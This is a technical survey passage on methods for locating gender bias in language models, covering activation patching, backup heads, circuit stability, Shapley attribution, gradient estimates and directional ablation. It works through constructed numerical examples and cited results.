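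But the score covers only one token, and formality depends on the whole reply. In one of the study's examples, the reply to the direct request starts with the subject line of an email, while the reply to the other request starts with "I'd be happy to help". A patch that switches one opening for the other would produce a large divergence even if the two emails were equally formal. The experiment shows that early layers carry the wording of the request, but it doesn't show which part of the model makes the reply less formal. A better test would measure the formality of full replies generated with the patch, and use rewrites that change the wording in ways unrelated to gender as a control.

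The contrast is also between phrasings rather than genders. Asking the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name had virtually no effect on the replies, which gives little support to Van Koevering and Field's suggestion that models may treat phrasing as a proxy for gender.

Even a score limited to the relevant words can miss an opposing head. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" in IOI sentences to "Mary" and copied in head outputs from the original sentences. GPT-2 small then gave the original answer a probability of only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than three points. Opposing head 11-10 lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to meet their detection threshold, but they did detect the head using the logit difference. When they used three unrelated names instead, the starting probability was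 0.05%, and they missed both opposing heads when measuring probability. The same could happen in a search for heads that lower the probability of "she" if the base prompt is about an engineer and "she" is already very unlikely.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend computing several scores, since this takes little extra work.

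### The choice of replacement

Researchers can also create the contrast by adding random noise to the vectors of a few tokens instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with natural swaps in a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of the MLP layers peaked clearly in the middle of the model, and the peak was two to five times as high as with swaps.

They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. In ordinary IOI sentences, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, the heads did the same for the new correct name, but after noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Noise also made head 0-10, which normally helps with the task, look harmful.

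Different natural swaps can also give different results. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they detected at most one of the three name movers, whichever score they used. When they changed the first two names, almost every method detected all three. If a search for biased heads changes only the pronoun, or only the profession, it might miss important heads in the same way.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the replacement value partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny artificial transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. The connection seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but irrelevant under resample ablation, which puts the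 same information back. Earlier researchers had run automated searches with resample ablation but scored them against a circuit correct for zero ablation, so the searches seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit correct for resample ablation, all three searches recovered it perfectly.

On the nurse prompt, zero ablation would also pick out components that make the model predict a pronoun at all, while patching from the engineer prompt would leave them out. A researcher has to decide whether these components belong in an explanation of the bias.

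### How much do the results vary?

To check the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and found that the circuit kept 87% of the margin. Miller and colleagues repeated the check with small variations. Replacing the connections between heads instead of their whole outputs gave much higher figures. Resample ablation gave lower figures than mean ablation, and ablating at every position in the sentence also lowered the result. Some combinations gave figures above 100%, and others gave figures below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

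The percentage of the margin that a circuit keeps also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has margins of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has margins of 3.5 and 0.6. Both pairs average 2.05, so the circuit keeps 100% of the average margin. But it keeps 87.5% of the margin on the first prompt and 600% on the second, and those percentages average 344%. Miller and colleagues found percentages in the tens of thousands for some IOI sentences.

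Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, have since shown that such extremes are mostly harmless. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they found the worst percentages on prompts where the full model barely responded to the contrast. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the percentages were large because the denominator was close to zero. The same could easily happen in studies of bias, where many professions have a margin close to zero. Small denominators don't explain why different ablation methods give different results on average.

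In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change with the sample. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, subject–verb agreement and the Greater-Than task. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| What they varied | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
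|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of one dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 random resamples. The average overlap in their own experiments is well below that. Part of the variation comes from real differences between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompts. A common gradient-based approximation increased the variation, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

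Changing the search settings on the same data could reduce the overlap between circuits to 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI, both in the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B. The two IOI circuits had 6 and 9 connections and shared one, but circuits found with these settings gave a different answer from the full model on about 70% of prompts or more, so neither explains much. The Greater-Than circuits are stronger evidence that two largely different circuits can pass the same test about equally well, because they had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three, yet each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts.

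Wu and colleagues developed a more accurate gradient-based score and applied it to four subsets of 1,000 prompts each. The circuits overlapped at least as much as with the earlier method, so some of the instability came from that method. But they consider differences in circuits between sentence patterns much harder to remove. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence pattern. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

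This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases. However, Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement sentences, and their circuits come from averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between patterns. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. In one case they describe, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs in another.

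None of these robustness studies tested a social bias, and Méloux and colleagues caution that instability may look different in tasks with less clear-cut rules. Still, a researcher who uses the prompt "The nurse said that" to find the heads that produce a stereotype has little reason to assume, without testing, that the same heads produce it in "The patient thanked the nurse because".

### Do the benchmarks measure stereotyping?

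A precise effect on a benchmark score is of little use if the score doesn't measure stereotyping. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four benchmarks, including StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, and found that they often don't clearly state what they measure and rest on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. Veloso and Schütze cite the paper for the further warning that comparing results across such datasets can be misleading.

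Veloso and Schütze point out that the anti-stereotypical ending in StereoSet's gender section isn't necessarily associated with the other gender, so they couldn't calculate a gap between masculine and feminine answers. A component that affects the score on this section may therefore have nothing to do with the gender of the person described.

CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model gives to two nearly identical sentences. If the sentences name different groups, one may get a higher probability partly because the name of its group is a more common word. On WinoBias, a model that can't work out whom a pronoun refers to would seem fair, so removing a head that resolves pronouns could improve the score without changing any stereotype.

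The benchmarks can also fail to measure the damage a debiasing method does. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed the 50 neurons in Llama, the number of StereoSet examples with a stereotyped answer fell from 68 to 63 out of 104, a small improvement. But the share of correct answers on the factual prompts fell from 100% to about 90%.

*DiFair* (2023) tests models on sentences that leave a person's gender open, where a model should favor neither gender, and on sentences that specify it, where the model should follow the context. The tests showed that debiasing methods can make models fairer on the first kind but damage the factual knowledge they need for the second.

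### What would an unbiased model predict?

Vig and colleagues state that a perfectly unbiased model would give "he" and "she" the same probability, which means a margin of 0. Another possible standard is the actual make-up of the occupation. If a share $q$ of nurses are women, the margin that matches this share is

$$m^* = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Suppose that nine in ten nurses are women, so that $m^*$ is 2.20. In Vig and colleagues' worked example, GPT-2 small gives "she" 88% of the combined probability of "she" and "he", a margin of 1.98. By the standard of equal odds, the model strongly favours "she". By the occupational standard, its margin is 0.22 too low, which is a bias toward "he". A head that adds 0.8 to the margin is a source of bias under equal odds, but under the occupational standard it reduces the bias toward "he", and removing it would increase the error from 0.22 to 1.02. The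 occupational standard also depends on which country and year the figures come from.

The choice between them is a value judgement that may depend on the use. A program that estimates the composition of a workforce should reflect the real proportions, but one that drafts a reference for a nurse whose sex it doesn't know should probably not guess. Neither standard covers the second case, because a margin between "she" and "he" doesn't measure how likely the model is to write "they". Vig and colleagues ran separate experiments with "they" for this reason.

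*Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues, 2026) is an example of how a baseline can affect a conclusion. The researchers gave models dilemmas involving a criminal and a non-criminal and compared the probability of the answer "Criminal" with chance. It was 87.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and they describe the bias as eliminated in larger models. But if chance means an even split, 0.8% is further from it than 87.3%, and would count as unbiased only if a strong tendency to spare the criminal were not a bias. A raw probability of 0.8% could also mean that the model put most of its probability on words that name neither person. For models trained on the reasoning of other models, the study instead reports each answer's share among the valid ones, which makes the apparent return of the bias in those models harder to judge.

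Exact patching avoids the errors of gradient-based approximations, larger samples reduce chance differences, and removing heads jointly can expose backups. But even the exact effect of every combination of heads would apply only to the contrast and score that researchers had chosen. They would still have to decide whether "man" is a suitable contrast to "nurse", whether a benchmark sentence expresses a stereotype, and whether the nurse margin should be 0 or 2.20.

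Researchers can sometimes choose prompts on which the standards agree. In "My brother, a nurse, said that", the word "brother" settles the person's sex, so by either standard the margin should be about the same as after "My brother, an engineer, said that". Even here the agreement isn't perfect, because "she" could refer to a colleague, and a nurse's colleagues are more likely to be women than an engineer's.

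## Which methods take backups and interactions into account?

After choosing prompts and a score, researchers need a method that accounts for how components respond to one another. In the constructed model of the nurse prompt, backup head K writes more when head P is missing, and opposing head S cancels 40% of what the two write. Removing P therefore lowers the bias margin by only 0.36, from 1.32 to 0.96, although P writes 2.0. Other methods give different figures for P, mostly because they differ in how far they let K and S respond when P changes.

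### Freezing the heads that respond

A researcher can prevent repair by freezing K, which means holding K's output at its value from the undisturbed run while removing P. The table shows how the margin changes when P is removed.

| Frozen heads | K adds | S adds | Margin | Fall from 1.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | −0.64 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| K | 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| S | 1.6 | −0.88 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
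| K and S | 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.68 | 2.00 |

With both heads frozen, the fall equals P's direct effect. With only K frozen, it is the part of P's contribution that survives S's usual opposition. Gong and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to measure how much a head $u$ repairs after a researcher removes a set of heads $A$:

$$\text{repair}(u \mid A) = m(A \text{ removed}) - m(A \text{ removed},\ u \text{ frozen}).$$

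For K this is $0.96 - 0.12 = 0.84$.

Freezing can also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. In the last row, S still subtracts 0.88 to oppose an output that is no longer there, so the model seems to favour "he" after "The nurse said that". The fall of 2.00 correctly describes what P writes, but it would poorly predict the effect of deleting P.

Path patching applies the same idea to the routes between components. To measure how head H affects a later component, the receiver, Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

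1. Run the nurse prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the contrasting prompt and save H's output.
3. Run the nurse prompt with H's output from the contrasting prompt and all other heads frozen. Save the input that the receiver gets.
4. Run the nurse prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved value, and record the margin.

The receiver can be another head or the final residual stream. Researchers usually work backwards, looking first for heads that affect the logits and then for heads that affect those heads. The first two runs can be reused for every head, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one receiver takes about 290 runs per pair of prompts.

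The procedure blocks less repair than it may seem to, because Wang and colleagues freeze the other heads in the third run but not in the fourth. Suppose an early head supplies P with the information that the prompt is about a nurse. With P as the receiver, the fourth run takes away P's output, K responds as usual, and the early head gets a score of 0.36. To prevent that response, a researcher would have to freeze K in the fourth run too.

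Some methods also fail to exclude compensation by MLP layers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) follows Wang's procedure in GPT-2 medium and recomputes the MLP layers in every run, so its score excludes repair by other heads but still includes anti-erasure by MLP neurons.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single routes to whole hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a list of the routes from prompt to output that supposedly matter. The researchers give the original text to those routes and an unrelated text to all the others, as if every route had its own copy of the components it passes through. If the list is right, the output should hardly change. They report

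$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the unlisted routes replaced}}{\text{average change with every route under test replaced}}.$$

They tried this on induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses that record to find what followed the current token last time. This lets the model predict "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". The routes in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding routes through other first-layer heads at the same positions raised the figure to 48.6%. An account can therefore describe a real mechanism and still omit most of the heads' effect.

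The method needs a list of routes to test, and there are too many to try them all. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a route can pass through any one head in each layer or skip the layer. That gives $13^{12}$ routes, about 23 trillion, before counting MLP layers and word positions.

### AND, OR and addition

Freezing is most useful when a researcher already suspects which component responds. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines noising with denoising to look for redundant components automatically. It classifies the connections into a component as an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. In a simplified version of the paper's toy model, two heads each write 1 and a later layer receives the sum $x$.

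| Gate | Later layer's output | Both heads active | One active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\max(0,\ x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1-\max(0,\ 1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | $x$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Noising one head of an OR gate leaves the output unchanged. What happens next depends on the kind of search:

- A step-by-step search deletes the head it tests first, since the output hasn't changed. It then finds that deleting the other head destroys the output, and keeps it. The circuit contains half of the gate, and the order of testing determines which half.
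- A learned mask also keeps one head, because a second one would make the circuit larger without improving it. The starting values of the mask determine which.
- A gradient method finds neither. At $x = 2$ the OR function is flat, so both slopes are zero.

Denoising finds both heads of an OR gate but not both heads of an AND gate. Both noising and denoising find the connections in an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

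When either of two components can produce a behaviour on its own, as in an OR gate, a circuit that includes only one of them can pass the usual test of faithfulness. But if a developer deletes that circuit, the behaviour continues because the other component still produces it. A circuit that explains a stereotype could therefore omit components that must also be deleted to remove the stereotype.

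Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, in GPT-2 small on IOI, the Greater-Than task and grammatical agreement. Deleting the circuits from the combined search did more damage than deleting those from noising alone, and the combined circuits varied less between random seeds. With a learned mask and 1,000 connections on IOI, circuits from noising alone differed from one another by about 90 more connections than the combined circuits did. The combined search takes modestly more computation, since it runs in two directions instead of one. But the combined circuits were about as faithful as the others, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage.

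The gates also fit what researchers already knew about IOI. Heads feeding into an OR gate nearly always had the same function, while those feeding into an AND gate usually had different functions.

The classification depends on the cutoff each search uses to decide which connections to keep. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will contain many ADDER connections that the denoising circuit lacks, and these will be mistaken for AND connections. Chen and colleagues limit this problem by making the two circuits the same size, but they treat equal size as an assumption.

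A dormant backup causes a different error. In the constructed model, P has an effect of 0.36 when measured by noising and 1.20 when measured by denoising, while K has an effect of 0.12 by either method. With a threshold of 0.5, P would count as one input of an OR gate whose other input is missing. With a threshold of 0.1, both heads would count as ADDER inputs. The OR gate describes two heads that are active at the same time, but a backup is usually inactive while the head it backs up is working.

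### Searching again after a removal

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find dormant backups. A researcher supplies a set of primary heads $A$, such as the name movers, and the method tests every other head $u$ twice, once with the primary heads in place and once without them:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ when } A \text{ is gone}) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ when } A \text{ is present}).$$

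Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the logits change. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its normal probability, averaged over prompts. The second term is subtracted so that a head that matters equally in both situations scores zero.

In the constructed model, the square of the change in the margin is a simple stand-in for $\mathcal{E}$. Removing K lowers the margin by 0.12 with P present and by 0.96 without P, so K scores $0.96^2 - 0.12^2 = 0.91$ and looks like a backup. Removing S raises the margin by 0.88 with P present and by 0.64 without P, so S scores $0.64^2 - 0.88^2 = -0.36$ and does not look like a backup.

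A small example is enough to prove Gong and colleagues' result that measurements of the intact model can miss a dormant backup. Take a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$ that both have an output of 1. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 once they are gone, and suppose the model adds

$$\big[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\big]\,w$$

to its logits, where $w$ is the contribution that produces the behaviour. No later component uses $n$. In the intact model the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is, so the two heads have the same output, the same slope of zero and the same ablation effect of zero. After the removal the bracket equals $b$, and deleting the backup destroys the whole contribution.

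Real backups are rarely completely dormant, so Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores recover the eight official backup name movers in GPT-2 small. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | When it measures a head | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method | Intact model | 0.665 |
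| Size of ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Change between the two | 0.941 |

The official list of backup heads is an imperfect standard, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effects of three of the eight heads barely grow when the name movers are removed. The freezing test is better evidence because it doesn't use the list. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads with the highest scores, and the margin fell by a further 0.90 logits. It fell by 0.57 when they froze the official backups instead, and by 0.27, with a large uncertainty of 0.37, when they froze eight random heads. The method apparently found heads that do more of the repair than the official ones.

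The results outside this circuit are weaker. The score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, which included induction heads and heads that detect repeated words. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the ranking was a poor guide to how much each head repaired.

The method takes little compute. Applying it to the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers required 284 evaluations and took 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor with 48 prompts. The 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B took six minutes.

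The main difficulty for a study of bias is that the researcher has to supply the right primary heads. When Gong and colleagues used 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the AUC fell to 0.40. No comparable list of primary heads exists for the nurse margin, and repair may have distorted the searches that could provide one. Direct effects are a reasonable starting point, since P's contribution of 2.0 can be measured without removing anything.

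The score also does not account for the direction of an effect. A head that opposes the behaviour more strongly after the removal would rank as a backup. Conversely, head 11-2 would not, even though it switches from opposing the correct name to supporting it. Its effect is smaller after the switch in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, so a score based on the margin alone would be negative. Researchers therefore need the freezing test as well as the ranking.

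### Dividing the margin among the heads

An auditor may want shares that add up to the whole bias. Shapley values provide them. Ma and colleagues used them to divide a classifier's accuracy, but the same calculation works for the margin. Let $v(C)$ be the margin when only the heads in the set $C$ are active. With $n$ heads in total, the value of head $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\,\big].$$

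The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the heads in $C$ return before head $i$. With three heads, there are only six orders.

| Order of return | P adds | K adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, K, S | 2.00 | 0.20 | −0.88 |
| P, S, K | 2.00 | 0.12 | −0.80 |
| K, P, S | 0.60 | 1.60 | −0.88 |
| K, S, P | 0.36 | 1.60 | −0.64 |
| S, P, K | 1.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| S, K, P | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0 |
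| Average | 1.09 | 0.77 | −0.53 |

The averages add up to the full margin of 1.32, apart from rounding. K's share is 58% of the margin, which is surprisingly large for a head that writes 0.2 and whose removal lowers the margin by 0.12. In half of the orders, K is restored before P, and K writes 1.6 when P is absent.

The interactions show exactly where K's share comes from. The formula for two groups extends to any number of heads, with one interaction for every subset of two or more, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove. Here the terms are:

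| Heads | Contribution to the margin of 1.32 |
|---|---|
| P alone | 0.36 |
| K alone | 0.12 |
| S alone | −0.88 |
| P and K | 0.84 |
| P and S | 0.24 |
| K and S | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.56 |

A Shapley value gives each head its single effect and an equal part of every interaction in which it takes part. For K, this is

$$0.12 + \frac{0.84}{2} + \frac{0.08}{2} + \frac{0.56}{3} \approx 0.77.$$

More than half of K's share therefore reflects its ability to replace P. The share is useful to a developer who plans to delete heads and needs to know which ones could sustain the bias, but it would mislead a reader who took 58% to mean that K produces most of the preference for "she" when the model runs normally.

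The computation required grows quickly with the number of heads. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) limits it by dividing credit among three parts of a single head: the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which it copies. Three parts have only eight combinations, so the calculation is exact. Dividing credit among all 144 heads of GPT-2 small requires sampling, and the 250 random orders that Ma and colleagues used would take 36,000 runs for each prompt.

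Even with sampling, most of the combinations are badly damaged models. On average, half of the other heads are missing when a given head is restored. A model in that state may barely be able to produce sentences, and its preference between "she" and "he" may have little to do with the complete model's bias.

### Faster estimates from gradients

Testing components one at a time becomes impractical when the components are small. Chinchilla 70B, for example, has 2.7 billion neuron outputs on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from the slope. If $\delta$ is the difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts, the estimated effect is

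$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta \cdot \nabla m,$$

where $\nabla m$ describes how the margin responds to small changes in that output. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the estimate can miss an important component. One occurs when attention is saturated. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to "nurse", a small change in its input barely changes the weights, although replacing the input completely might redirect them. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the slope only for the rest of the model.

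The other error occurs when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later components. If the two effects are +1.00 and −0.95, the true total is 0.05, but an estimate that exaggerates the second by 5% gives 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues correct this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −0.95, the estimate rises to about 1.00. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered some neurons that the plain estimate had ranked far too low. The improved method, AtP\*, combines both corrections.

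Kramár and colleagues judge their estimates by how well they agree with noising one component at a time, so the estimates share the weaknesses of noising. In the constructed model, the slope of the margin with respect to P's output is 0.18 on the nurse prompt, because K and S both respond. Multiplying by P's output of 2.0 gives 0.36. Attribution patching matches ablation exactly here, so it understates P's contribution by the same amount. Kramár and colleagues note the disagreement with direct effects and suggest that GradDrop may partly reduce it, since it blocks some of the later response. This method had an AUC of 0.665 in Gong and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that the reduction is not enough to find backups.

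Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports redundancy that gradients don't account for. Ye trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and looked for components with large gradients but small effects when ablated. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, 14 times as much.

That comparison exaggerates the interaction because it divides the joint damage by the average single effect instead of by the sum. Removing four independent components would do four times the average damage. Ye counted 35 attention heads of this kind across the ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. If the joint ablations covered about that many, the damage was roughly four times the sum of the single effects. Some of the excess could also come from the scoring, which counts a sequence as correct only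 if every number is in the right place.

Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. But the joint ablation shows that they matter as a group, which the large gradients indicated better than the single ablations did. Ye also measured gradients with respect to the model's weights, which attribution patching does not do, and the networks had only four layers. The result is therefore better evidence for testing components jointly than for any conclusion about attribution patching in language models.

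### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine how far the slope departs from the effect it is supposed to estimate. The error is

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top Q\,\delta + \text{a smaller remainder},$$

where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's output. Suppose later layers turn a head's output $x$ into a margin of $2x - x^2$, and $x$ is 1 in the nurse run. Setting $x$ to 0 removes the whole margin of 1, but the slope at $x = 1$ is zero, so attribution patching gives an effect of 0. The second derivative is −2, and the correction is $\frac{1}{2} \times (-1)^2 \times (-2) = -1$, which is exactly right.

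The correction needs one additional backward pass for each head. To save time, a researcher can apply it only where the estimate looks unreliable, using the ratio

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top Q\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. On IOI in GPT-2, correcting only the heads with a ratio above 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. Head 4-11, which had a ratio of 1.32, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

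Zhang and Wang also tried a version that divides the change into five steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error, as a share of the range of effects, for the five heads with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | Slope alone | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
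| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well for IOI in two of the models. In Pythia-410M, the change in the heads' outputs is too large for a single step, which overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, even five steps help little. If stereotypes resemble stored facts more than they resemble IOI, a corrected estimate could still be far from the true effect.

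Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This may explain why local corrections, such as GIM's, don't improve estimates for single heads. GIM did worse than the uncorrected slope in 12 of 13 comparisons, although it performs better at finding circuits, the task it was designed for.

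Although its formula resembles the one for interactions, this correction involves only the head's own change, whereas an interaction depends on how that change combines with the change in everything else. In the constructed model, the margin is a straight-line function of P's output on the nurse prompt, so the correction is zero and P's score remains 0.36. Zhang and Wang state that joint patches involve additional terms between pairs of components, and that the number of passes needed to measure all of them would grow with the square of the number of components.

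### Which of them have researchers tried on a social bias?

Most tests of the methods that best detect backups have used names and repeated text. The table compares the methods' results for P and K with the evidence on social bias. The compute figures are for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and one pair of prompts.

| Method | P | K | Approximate cost | Tests on social bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching to the logits | 2.00 | 0.20 | 290 runs | Wang and Goldowsky-Dill tested other tasks. Chintam and colleagues used a related search over connections for gender bias. |
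| Noising and denoising | 0.36 and 1.20 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 290 runs | Vaidyanathan and colleagues used Vig's gender-bias prompts. Chen and colleagues' gates cover only other tasks. |
| Conditional co-ablation | Supplied by the researcher | Effect grows from 0.12 to 0.96 | 290 runs | Gong and colleagues tested IOI, induction and related tasks. |
| Shapley values | 1.09 | 0.77 | 36,000 runs with 250 orders | Ma and colleagues divided the accuracy of a stereotype classifier, not the model's own preference. |
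| Attribution patching | 0.36 | 0.12 | 2 runs and 1 backward pass | Prama and colleagues ranked connections for group bias. Yang and colleagues used a related slope for gender. |
| Second-order correction | 0.36 | 0.12 | Up to 2 backward passes per head | Zhang and Wang tested IOI, factual recall and Greater-Than. |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues come closest to measuring interactions between components in a social bias. But their comparison of noising and denoising doesn't identify which heads compensate for which, and they change the gender of a word in their prompts rather than comparing two occupations.

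A researcher could fill this gap with existing tools. They could run conditional co-ablation on nurse and engineer prompts, using the heads with the largest direct effects on the "she" minus "he" margin as the primary set. Freezing the heads that gain importance would then show whether those heads maintain the margin, and the sister prompt would show whether they do the same where "she" is correct. The search for backups would take a few seconds in GPT-2 small.

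## Do directions and features locate a bias better than whole heads do?

Most of the methods compared so far treat a head as a single unit, but one head can do several jobs. In GPT-2 small, each head computes 64 numbers per token, enough to carry both the subject's gender and whether the subject is singular or plural. Removing the head to get rid of the gender information also removes the information about singular and plural. Researchers therefore look for smaller units, mainly directions, features and neurons.

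### What the smaller units are

A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1, and the amount of it in an activation $x$ is $v \cdot x$. Researchers find directions by subtracting the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another, by training a classifier, or by searching for the direction that changes the output most when they patch it. They can then remove the direction, steer along it, or patch in its value from another run.

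| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Removal | $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$ |
| Steering with strength $\alpha$ | $x + \alpha v$ |
| Patching | $x + (v \cdot x_{\text{source}} - v \cdot x)\,v$ |

If a head's output is (3, 4), with gender in the first coordinate and grammatical number in the second, removing the gender direction leaves (0, 4), while zeroing the whole head leaves (0, 0). Several directions together form a subspace, which researchers can remove in the same way.

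A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many directions at once. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where each $v_i$ is a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. To ablate a feature, a researcher sets $f_i$ to zero or to its average. In the model Marks and colleagues studied, the very small Pythia-70M, the list had 64 times as many features as the activation had coordinates, and the error still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

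*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, because the neuron always writes the same vector. A neuron is part of the model itself, whereas a direction depends on the researcher's choice of prompts and a feature depends on the autoencoder's training.

### Removing four directions instead of a head

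*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of removal. Its method, ROBIN, first ranks heads by how sensitive the probability of a pronoun is to their attention weights. For each of the top 20 heads, it then records how the head's output changes when "he" replaces "she" in up to 400 WinoBias sentences. It finds the four directions that account for most of this change and subtracts them from the head's output whenever the model runs.

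The gap in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the two pronouns. Perplexity isn't comparable between the BERT and GPT-2 models, because Jahan had to calculate it differently.

| Model | Gap, original | Gap, 20 heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, 20 heads zeroed | Perplexity, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
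| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN did far less damage to the models' general ability than zeroing did. It reduced the gap slightly more than zeroing did in BERT and GPT-2, but less in the two smaller models. The rankings used for the two methods shared 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads, so the results differ mostly because of what Jahan removed from the heads rather than which heads were chosen.

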